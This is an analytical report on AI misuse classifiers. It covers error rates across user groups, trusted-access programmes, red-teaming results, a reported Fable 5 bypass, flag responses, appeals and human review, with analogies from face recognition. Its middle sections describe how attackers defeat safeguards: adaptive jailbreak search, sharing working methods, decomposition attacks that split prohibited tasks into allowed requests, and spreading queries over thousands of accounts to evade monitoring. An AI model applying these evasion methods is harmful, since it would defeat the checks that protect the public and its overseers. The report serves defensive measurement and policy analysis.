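Because error rates differ by subject, they can also differ between demographic groups, even if the classifier has no information about the user. Suppose it flags 5% of harmless health and biology requests and 0.01% of other harmless requests. If health and biology requests make up 2% of women's harmless traffic and 1% of men's, perhaps because more women work in nursing, the false positive rate is 0.11% for women and 0.06% for men. A group's risk in face searches also depends on more than the algorithm.

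Testing whether a classifier itself treats groups differently requires holding the request constant and changing only the language, dialect or stated identity. If women and men who ask the same question are flagged equally often, the remedy is to make the classifier more precise on health questions. If the rates differ, something in the wording or stated identity affects the score, and better rules on health won't necessarily remove the difference.

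There is much less public evidence on this question than in face recognition, where government laboratories in the United States and Britain publish error rates by sex, ethnicity and age. AI companies rarely publish false positive rates by user group. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, for example, gives an average for all sessions and names the restricted topics, but does not break down false positives by profession, country or language.

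The highest error rates, which matter most, would be the easiest to measure. Estimating an average rate of 0.05% to within 20% takes about 200,000 harmless requests, but about 2,000 are enough for a group with a rate of 5%. Companies could start by comparing requests by subject and language, which would not require collecting anyone's race or religion. Outsiders could test a fixed set of harmless questions from groups such as nurses, chemistry teachers and network administrators, and repeat the test after every update.

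### Trusted access

A company can verify some of its users and give them looser safeguards instead of improving the classifier for everyone. These trusted access programmes resemble the proposal to set separate face recognition thresholds for different groups, but they group people by verified work rather than by race or sex.

Verifying users supplies information that the text of a request often lacks, such as whether a server's owner has agreed to a break-in test. And if misuse is ten times rarer among verified users, a company that weighs errors the same way for everyone should require about ten times as much evidence to flag one of them.

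OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May 2026. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 have the standard safeguards. Verified defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malware, look for vulnerabilities or check that a fix works. The third level provides a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. It began as a limited preview for people who protect critical infrastructure.

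OpenAI illustrates the access levels with a vulnerability that was already public. When an ordinary user asked for a working demonstration, the system flagged the chat or offered safer help. A verified defender got the demonstration but no help running it against a live system, which GPT-5.5-Cyber did provide. Stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems are supposed to stay blocked for verified defenders.

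Like separate face recognition thresholds, looser safeguards attract impostors, who here would want a stolen account instead of a stolen passport. OpenAI therefore requires members to protect their accounts against phishing. Since June 2026, individuals who use its most permissive models have had to turn on its strongest account security.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program first gave vetted defenders looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, which are less capable than the Mythos models. In August, Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* to allow more dual-use work on Opus and Sonnet, and later on the Mythos models. The Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and keeps the model's other safeguards in place.

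Biologists waited months for access. When Anthropic blocked most biology in June, it expected to admit some biomedical researchers and companies "in the coming weeks". By September it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organisations. On its page for the November release, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life-science researchers and security teams to apply and says that access currently goes to vetted organisations.

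The people who benefit most are professionals at established institutions, who can prove what they do and whose work triggers the most flags. For a drug company, the programme may remove nearly all the false positives that matter. Many others with high false positive rates have less chance of joining:

- Students, teachers and patients ask about biology but do not work in it. The August update helped them more than verification could.
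- Independent researchers and very small firms may lack an institution to vouch for them. OpenAI's programme accepts individuals and lists security education among its uses. Anthropic mentioned vetted individuals in September, but its page for Mythos 5.2 refers to organisations.
- Researchers outside the United States could not use Mythos 5.1 at first, whatever their qualifications. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit international partners.
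- AI safety researchers do not fit either of Anthropic's programmes, which cover cybersecurity and the life sciences but not AI development.
- Someone flagged for dialect or phrasing has no profession to verify that would explain the flag.

Data rules may exclude some users who would otherwise qualify. Anthropic normally keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, which some organisations' confidentiality rules forbid. It exempts eligible customers of the cyber programme who already have an agreement that it will not keep their data, and is developing a system that would store the data with the customer instead.

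Choosing who gets access also has commercial effects. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. In August, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic was prioritising organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements as it expanded access to Mythos. This makes sense for preventing the worst attacks, but a small security firm that fails to qualify has to compete with firms whose tools refuse less often. A small hospital without a security team may be easier to attack and less able to apply for access.

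Trusted access can increase the number of flags on users who don't have it. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmless virology requests a day and one harmful one. If verified scientists send 9,000 of the harmless requests and move to a separate programme, misuse among the remaining requests rises from one in 10,001 to one in 1,001. A company that sets its threshold by weighing the harm from missed misuse against the harm from wrongful flags should then flag virology questions from unverified users more readily. More of the remaining 1,000 harmless requests, which come from people who could not join or never applied, would be blocked.

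## What happens to the error rates when attackers adapt?

A miss rate measures how often a classifier misses attacks from a particular set, so it changes when attackers change their methods. Most harmless users keep sending the same kinds of requests after a block, but an attacker has a reason to try something else.

Even an attacker who learns nothing gains from persistence. If the miss rate is m and the attacker makes k independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

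1 − (1 − m)^k.

This is the formula for false matches in a gallery, with tries in place of enrolled people. It gives:

| Miss rate | Success within 10 tries | Within 100 tries | Within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost certain |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a classifier's miss rate falls to a tenth of what it was, an attacker needs to send about ten times as many requests for the same chance of success. That is a serious obstacle for someone typing by hand, but much less of one for someone who has automated the attack.

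### Learning, reuse and sharing

Real attempts to get past a classifier are not independent. Suppose attackers know 1,000 methods, of which ten always work and 990 never do. A method picked at random works 1% of the time. An attacker who keeps repeating a failed method will never succeed, while one who tries a new method each time has a 65% chance of success within 100 tries. After that, the attacker can reuse the working method, and the classifier's miss rate on their requests is 100%.

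Sharing methods has a larger effect. If 100 attackers each send 100 requests using random methods, about 100 of the 10,000 requests get through. If one attacker then publishes a working method and half of the others adopt it, the overall miss rate rises from 1% to about 50%, even though the classifier has not changed.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones. An uncensored language model attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests covering ten kinds of harm. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The success rates were:

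| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Search guided by the model's replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Part of a search's advantage comes from extra tries, because it can send many prompts for each harmful request. But the fixed templates had six tries per request and succeeded on at most 1% of the requests to Opus 4.8, so most of the difference seems to come from adapting to the replies.

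More searching brought diminishing returns. Each search had up to three rounds, and a little over half of the successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first, compared with the third or so expected if every round had the same small chance of success. Some harmful requests evidently get through easily while others keep failing, so the formula for independent tries would overstate how often a longer search of this kind succeeds.

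A defence can look strong if testers use only published attacks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly every published technique tested could be detected by at least one safety filter, but the filters differed greatly. In attacks on a small Llama model, one technique got past OpenAI's moderation filter 76% of the time and past LlamaGuard, another filter, 20% of the time. An attacker who knows or can discover which filter a service uses will choose the technique that works best against it. The relevant miss rate is therefore the filter's highest for any known technique, and an average across techniques is too optimistic.

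### Red-teaming Constitutional Classifiers++

Companies estimate how well a classifier resists adaptive attackers by paying people to attack it, a practice called red-teaming. For Anthropic's weapons classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight target questions and offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

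The table shows the results for the four systems, with 95% intervals that treat vulnerabilities as independent random events:

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
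| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The production system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability found in about 1,736 hours of work. Its interval covers most of the older design's interval. If both systems were equally easy to break and the 14 vulnerabilities were spread at random across the 893,000 queries, the production system would have at most one of them about 15% of the time. These counts alone therefore do not establish that the production system is harder to break than the older design.

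There is somewhat better evidence that the three newer systems as a group improved on the old one. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If their underlying rate were the same as the old system's, a result at least this good would occur about 4% of the time.

Even that comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed the campaign for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards methods that answer every question. The samples and criteria should make testers more effective, but the smaller rewards for partial success may discourage them from submitting methods that answer only six questions.

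Cunningham and colleagues also looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across a whole domain. Four methods got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail from the older design, and one did so from the exchange classifier. None did from the production system, but this doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. The bounty campaign also found none for the cascade without a probe, and experts outside the bounty programme later found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

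One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is also not a miss rate. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the best probe alone had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. At that rate, an attacker making independent tries would have an even chance of getting at least one through within 50. The two numbers differ mainly because the probe test counted single exchanges, while a high-risk vulnerability is one method that gets detailed answers to most of the questions. The single-exchange rate is more relevant to an attacker who needs only one missing fact, and the vulnerability count is more relevant to a novice who needs help with every step.

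Attacks that get past the classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise both the question and the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's usefulness on these questions. Attackers may find methods that reduce accuracy less.

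The testers also discovered software bugs that acted as jailbreaks. A more accurate classifier would not have helped against these.

### Tests of Fable 5.1 and other recent models

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker instead of a fixed list of prompts. The attacker is a language model without safeguards that may call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times per task. It learns when the classifiers have blocked a request and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. Each task has a concrete goal in a sealed test environment, such as a simulated ransomware attack, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it. Anthropic ran every model eight times and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

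Three outside organisations tested Fable 5.1 as well:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Automated attacks on 24 code files and 200 questions | No working exploit, useful answers to 2 dual-use questions |

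These tests are too small to detect very rare failures. If Fable 5.1 had one serious vulnerability per 198,000 queries, the rate observed for the production weapons classifiers, a test with 6,500 requests would have about a 3% chance of finding one.

Trajectory Labs also tried decomposition attacks in ten sessions, dividing a prohibited task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. The classifiers blocked the requests that stated the overall goal, so Fable 5.1 never received it. Four of the sessions produced a working exploit, but only because a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Under Anthropic's rules, the classifiers made no mistake on the individual requests. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, which would mean that Fable 5.1 added little.

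The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists take to break a system. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute got past the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. UKTN (2025) describes the improvement as roughly 40-fold. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that the institute's team recently took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

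Seven hours of work will deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group. Most attackers would need longer, because the institute's testers are specialists with their own tools. But only the first person to find a method has to spend that time, since anyone who receives a copy can skip the search.

A newer model is not necessarily harder to break. In Franco's test, Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 under the two types of attack tried on both models. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. Fable 5 also returned no answer to 44% of the prompts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that got an answer, the guided search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5's advantage under search therefore came largely from answering less often, much as a classifier with a lower threshold catches more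 misuse by blocking more of everything. Under persuasive rewording the gap persisted, with success rates of 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1.

These results provide little evidence about the misuse classifiers themselves. Franco did not model a full production system with its filters and monitoring, and Fable's classifiers do not cover most of the ten kinds of harm, such as insults and copyright violations. In cybersecurity, which they do cover, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% against Opus 4.8. Classifier blocks could explain that gap, but the study did not separate them from the models' own refusals. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November, so results for the old version may not apply to the new one.

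### How attacks raise the false positive rate

A company that wants to keep its miss rate constant while attackers improve must lower its threshold or retrain its classifier. Suppose scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for harmful requests follow the same curve centred on 4.9. A threshold of 3.3 gives a false positive rate of 0.05% and a miss rate of about 5%.

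Attackers then learn to disguise their requests, which lowers the score of every harmful request by 1. At the same threshold, the miss rate rises to about 27%. To bring it back to 5%, the company has to lower the threshold to about 2.3. This raises the false positive rate to 1.1%, so harmless users get 22 times as many false flags as before, even though their own requests haven't changed.

Retraining the classifier to recognise the disguise can avoid some of this increase. But a good disguise resembles ordinary work, so the retrained classifier is likely to flag more of that work too.

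Soon after Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt it past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of the researchers' report and on June 12 imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

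Anthropic then worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Harmless users had lost all access to the model for 19 days, which harmed them more than any plausible classifier threshold would have over the same period.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure applies only to the reported technique, and attackers who vary it may succeed more often. If 1% of attempts got through at random, the original technique would also have a 50% chance of working at least once in 69 tries. Anthropic says that what still gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

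In exchange, the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, but even a small one would be noticeable. If the classifier flagged an extra 0.01% of harmless requests, and the flags were independent, it would interrupt about 1% more coding sessions of 100 requests each.

Anthropic considers the bypass minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic therefore says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that Fable 5's safety margin happened to block. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

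If Anthropic is right, the retraining prevented very little harm, and under the cost rule it justified few extra false positives. Its main benefit would have been to get the model back into use. But Anthropic was judging a failure of its own product, and its announcement does not give the government's assessment of how dangerous the bypass was. The government may also have worried that a method for eliciting low-risk behaviour could lead to one for eliciting riskier behaviour.

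The extra false positives aren't necessarily permanent, and Fable 5.1 brought fewer of them in September. But a new bypass could lead to another hasty block, followed by months of refinement.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Companies and governments have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Just after Fable 5's launch, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have broken its safeguards, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and combines scores for four questions:

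- Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: on how many different targets and tasks does it work?
- Ease of weaponization: how much effort and skill does it take to turn the method into an attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain the method?

A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a provisional level. Reviewers may not lower that level, but they may raise it, for example if no fix is available soon.

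The last two questions cover much of what a fixed miss rate leaves out. A method that is already public and works on the first try can be widely used within a day, while one that takes an expert months may never spread.

Each CJS level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1, and a company could accept 125 times as many false positives to stop it. According to Anthropic, the bypass in the Amazon report offered attackers nothing new, so it would presumably have been rated CJS-0.

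Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. A company's next jailbreak can therefore receive a lower rating because competitors have released stronger models, even if the company hasn't improved its safeguards.

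### Deliberate attacks on biometric systems

Biometric testers face the same problem. They usually measure the false match rate (FMR) by comparing genuine samples from different people, known as random impostors. These comparisons show how often a stranger matches by accident, but they do not include anything an attacker has made to match.

In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a cast of a fingerprint. A good fake closely resembles the enrolled person's face or fingerprint, so the matching software correctly gives it a high score. The FMR does not predict how often this works, and a stricter threshold does little to stop it. The system needs a separate detector that decides whether the sample comes from a live person. That detector also makes mistakes and will turn away some genuine users, just as Fable 5's new classifier interrupted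 some ordinary programmers.

A morphed photograph blends two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. In the earlier bell-curve example, scores for strangers centred on 0, scores for two photos of the same person centred on 8, and the threshold was 5. If a morph's scores against each of the two people centred on 6, with the same spread, about 84% of attempts with the morph would succeed, even though the FMR is one in 3.5 million. Raising the threshold to 6.5 would still let 31% through, and the system would reject 6.7% of genuine travellers instead of 0.13%.

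Synthetic fingerprints can be designed to match many people at once. They work best on phones, whose small sensors record only part of a finger and so have less detail to compare. In *DeepMasterPrints* (2018), Bontrager and colleagues used a neural network to create such prints and searched for the ones that matched the most people. At a setting where a random print should match one person in 1,000, their best print matched more than one in five. Tests using random people's fingerprints could not have revealed this weakness, because real fingerprints are not optimised to match strangers.

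Measuring a misuse classifier's miss rate on undisguised harmful requests is like measuring a face recognition system's false match rate (FMR) on random impostors. Red-teaming is like testing that system with masks and morphed photos. But an impostor at a passport gate gets only a few tries and risks arrest, while someone attacking an AI service can usually try again from another account.

### How volume helps attackers and defenders

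At high volume, attackers are hard to detect from overall statistics. The service in the earlier example, with a billion requests a day, has about 500,000 false flags a day. If an attacker needs 198,000 queries to find a serious vulnerability, as Anthropic's testers did, and spreads them over 30 days, a classifier that flags half of them adds 3,300 flags a day, or 0.7%. Ordinary changes in traffic could easily hide that increase.

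The same attack is obvious if it comes from one account, because a typical user who sends 20 requests a day gets a false flag about once every 100 days. The attacker therefore has to spread the queries over many accounts. If the company investigates any account with 15 flags in a year, the attacker would need about 7,000 accounts to stay below that limit. That many accounts would be expensive, but a well-funded group might manage it.

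Defenders can respond by linking accounts that share a payment method, a network address or unusual wording. If a company could sort the 7,000 accounts into groups of ten, each group would have about 140 flags. But links can be wrong. Two hundred students on a security course may use the same campus network to ask nearly identical questions about the same exercise, and they would look much like one attacker with 200 accounts.

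Repetition also helps the defender. Suppose a second monitor reviews conversations afterwards and has a 1% chance of detecting each use of a working jailbreak. By the formula for repeated tries, the monitor has about a 10% chance of detecting the method if only its inventor uses it, ten times, and about a 95% chance if other people use it 300 times. Sharing a method therefore makes it more harmful but shortens the time it works, provided the company retrains its classifier soon after discovering it.

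The strength of this protection depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Copying a model's abilities takes millions of exchanges, and a long hacking campaign may take thousands, so the defender has many chances to notice. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon might need only a few answers and could stop before anyone detects the method, so the classifier has to work the first time.

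Detecting patterns over many requests also requires keeping records. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic retains data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to help it catch new attacks and abuse spread over several requests, and to reduce false positives. An attacker who makes ten attempts a day needs 40 days to make 400, so Anthropic would never have more than 300 of those attempts on record at once unless it had kept some for longer.

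Telling users about a flag helps attackers as well as honest users. An honest user who sees Fable 5's fallback notice can rephrase the question or complain, but an attacker learns that the last attempt failed. Hiding the fallback would slow attackers down, though they might still notice the worse answers. It would also leave wrongly flagged users with weaker answers and no explanation.

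## What should follow from a flag?

A response to flags is justified when the good it does on the correct flags exceeds the harm it does on the wrong ones. Let p be the precision, B the benefit of the response when a flag is right, and H its harm to the user when the flag is wrong. The company should act when

p × B > (1 − p) × H,

or equivalently when p > H / (B + H). The more a response hurts an innocent user, the higher the precision it needs.

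The table puts invented values on six responses, each of which prevents $10,000 of harm when the flag is right. The last column is for 1,000 flags with a precision of 0.2%. Two of those flags are right, so the total benefit is $20,000:

| Response | Harm per wrong flag | Precision needed | Harm from 998 wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | $0.10 | 0.001% | $100 |
| Refusal | $1 | 0.01% | $998 |
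| Paused chat | $5 | 0.05% | $4,990 |
| Account restricted for a week | $200 | 2% | $199,600 |
| Ban | $1,000 | 9% | $998,000 |
| Report to the police | $30,000 | 75% | $30 million |

A precision of 0.2%, about what the classifier had in the billion-request example, is easily high enough to justify a fallback. But banning 1,000 users flagged at that precision would do nearly $1 million of harm for $20,000 of benefit.

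Higher stakes lower the precision that the formula requires for a ban, but a ban should get credit only for the harm it prevents beyond what a milder response would. If each correct flag prevented $10 million of harm, a precision of only 0.01% would be enough. If a refusal has already stopped the dangerous answer, and a banned attacker can open another account, the ban might prevent a further $100,000 of harm. It would then need a precision of about 1%.

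A company can also set a separate threshold for each response to a flag, since precision is usually higher among high-scoring flags. It might use fallback for every flag and consider a ban only for the few with the highest scores.

### Fallbacks, notices and account limits

Anthropic mostly uses the mildest response, a visible fallback to a weaker model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that a label shows which model wrote the answer, and that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the chat, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get a refusal with no fallback.

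To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any answer appears. It says its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. Charging in those categories is sensible, but if misuse of biology is rare enough, most of the people charged for blocked biology requests will still be innocent.

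Developers need notices as well. Willison records that when Anthropic made its hidden limits on AI development visible in June 2026, it said flagged API requests would return a reason for the refusal.

OpenAI has used both rerouting and account limits. Its *Cyber Safety* page for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from early 2026, describes sending high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The page also says OpenAI planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases, because identity verification might not suit everyone whose account was affected.

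OpenAI's current rules for cyber models on the API still include account limits. OpenAI may cut off a business customer's whole organisation over suspicious activity, unless the customer labels each end user's requests with a separate identifier. With identifiers, it may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without them, a correct flag on one user of a customer with 10,000 users could take the model away from the other 9,999. Customers can appeal before the seven-day limit runs out.

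ChatGPT is getting a similar series of steps for violence. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats.

### Several flags on one account

Account limits depend on several flags being much stronger evidence than one. Suppose one user in a million is trying to misuse a service that uses the classifier from the billion-request example. After one flag, the chance that a user is trying to misuse the service is one in 527. After a second, independent flag, it is 78%, which would support a ban under the values in the table.

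But a harmless user whose work triggered the first flag will probably continue the same work. If half of that user's later requests also trigger the classifier, a second flag raises the chance of misuse only to one in 278. The second flag then adds very little evidence, because it mostly repeats the information in the first.

Fallback systems can themselves cause repeated flags. Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to Fable may trigger the same safeguards again, because the original request is still in the conversation. Its classifiers also check files, search results and the model's memory of earlier chats, so a flag can come from text the user never typed. A biologist who uploads one paper and asks ten questions about it might be flagged ten times for the same paragraph.

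A company should therefore count separate tasks instead of separate flags, and look for other kinds of evidence. A payment method linked to earlier bans, for example, would add information that a tenth flag on the same file would not. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards, but doesn't name them.

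### Appeals

Appeals reduce the harm of a wrong decision, so they reduce the precision needed to justify one. If a wrongful ban costs a user $1,000 but a quick appeal would limit the loss to $50, the precision needed falls from 9% to 0.5%. Appeals have this effect only if users know about them, the company responds quickly, and the reviewer can recognise a mistake.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of appeals. In the first half of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts and overturned about 1,000 bans, or 2.9% of appeals (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half of that year, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or 3.3% of appeals.

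The increase could mean that more of the bans were wrong or that reviewers became more willing to reverse them. It doesn't measure a classifier's error rate, because Anthropic also bans accounts for using the service from unsupported countries and for breaking its terms of service.

The number of wrongful bans is also unclear, since only 3.5% of banned users appealed. If every appeal decision was right, and people who didn't appeal were innocent no more often than those who did, the number of wrongful bans in the first half of 2026 was between 42,000 and 1.2 million. Someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, which suggests a figure well below the top of that range. But some innocent people will have moved to another service instead of appealing.

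A ban does less damage if users keep their data. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that banned users can still log in to export their data, though restrictions may apply depending on the violation. It also warns that appeals are taking longer than normal.

### Human reviewers

Reading every flag would take a very large staff. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag and reads for six hours a day can check 180. A service with a billion requests and 500,000 flags a day would need about 2,800 reviewers on duty. If each case took 20 minutes, enough time to read a long conversation and some account history, it would need about 28,000. Sending reviewers only the highest-scoring 1% of flags would reduce these numbers to about 28 and 280.

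Reviewing only appeals takes far fewer people. At ten minutes each, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would occupy about 85 full-time reviewers for six months. But innocent users lose their accounts first and have to ask for them back.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they confirm 95% of correct flags and 1% of wrong ones. They would then confirm about 900 of the day's 950 correct flags and 5,000 of its 500,000 wrong ones, a precision of 15%. According to the table, this is high enough for a ban but far too low for a police report. A second reviewer with the same error rates, whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would raise precision to 94%. If the second reviewer instead confirmed half of the first reviewer's mistakes, precision would be 26%.

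Research on biometric matching suggests that reviewers commonly share the mistakes of earlier decisions they have seen. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), volunteers judged whether pairs of photos showed the same person. When a pair came with an earlier decision, volunteers shifted their judgements towards it, whether they thought it came from a computer or a person. A second human reviewer who sees the first reviewer's verdict may therefore be no more independent than one who sees the classifier's verdict.

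*The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar effect among 23 working fingerprint examiners. The researchers secretly changed the order of the candidates a search system returned. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down.

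Practice alone does not prevent errors by human reviewers. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

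These experiments used faces and fingerprints, which are hard to compare by eye. Someone reading a conversation can at least follow its meaning, so misuse reviewers may defer less to the flag. A company could measure this by adding known harmless conversations to the queue and counting how many the reviewers confirm as misuse.

### Wrongful arrests after face searches

When police treat a weak lead from face recognition as an identification, they can arrest the wrong person. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A search using a poor surveillance image had returned his old driving-licence photo. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, the photo was only the ninth most likely match.

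Detectives then put the photo in a lineup, and a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the surveillance video picked Williams. The lineup added little independent evidence, since the software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor compared him with the same video.

Even an eyewitness identification is not fully independent after a face search, because the search is designed to find a lookalike. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The victim had picked her from a lineup after a face search returned her photo.

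James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time of the Williams case, estimated that the software by itself would misidentify people about 96% of the time. A precision of 4% is good enough for a lead, because checking where someone was on the day takes little work and barely harms them, but it is far too low to justify an arrest.

The 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit turned this distinction into rules. Detroit police may not make an arrest based solely on a face search or on a lineup that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they put that person's photo in a lineup. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit past cases in which face recognition led to an arrest warrant. It paid Williams $300,000.

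The ban on going straight from a search to a lineup matters most. New York police already treated a face match as only a lead, yet in April 2025 they arrested Trevis Williams after a search and a lineup. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

*Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025), found that 15 US police departments had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence against them. It counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide. Basic checks, such as looking into alibis, would probably have cleared most of the eight. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because many departments keep no public count of their searches and a wrongly accused person may never learn that a search took place.

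### Reports based on private messages and photos

A wrong report can do lasting harm even without an arrest. In *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill describes a San Francisco father who photographed his son's swollen groin at a nurse's request. Google's software flagged the photos as child sexual abuse, human reviewers did not notice the medical problem, and Google closed the father's account and filed a report. He lost his phone number and years of email and photos. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

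Google had little choice about reporting the images once it judged them abusive, because US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find. The law does not require them to search for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which received 126,597 from OpenAI in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and 15,079 from Anthropic.

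About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier designed to detect new material, as did Google's report in the father's case. The classifier can wrongly flag a medical photo that nobody else has seen, but such a photo is very unlikely to match a known fingerprint, so reviewers need to take more care with the classifier's flags.

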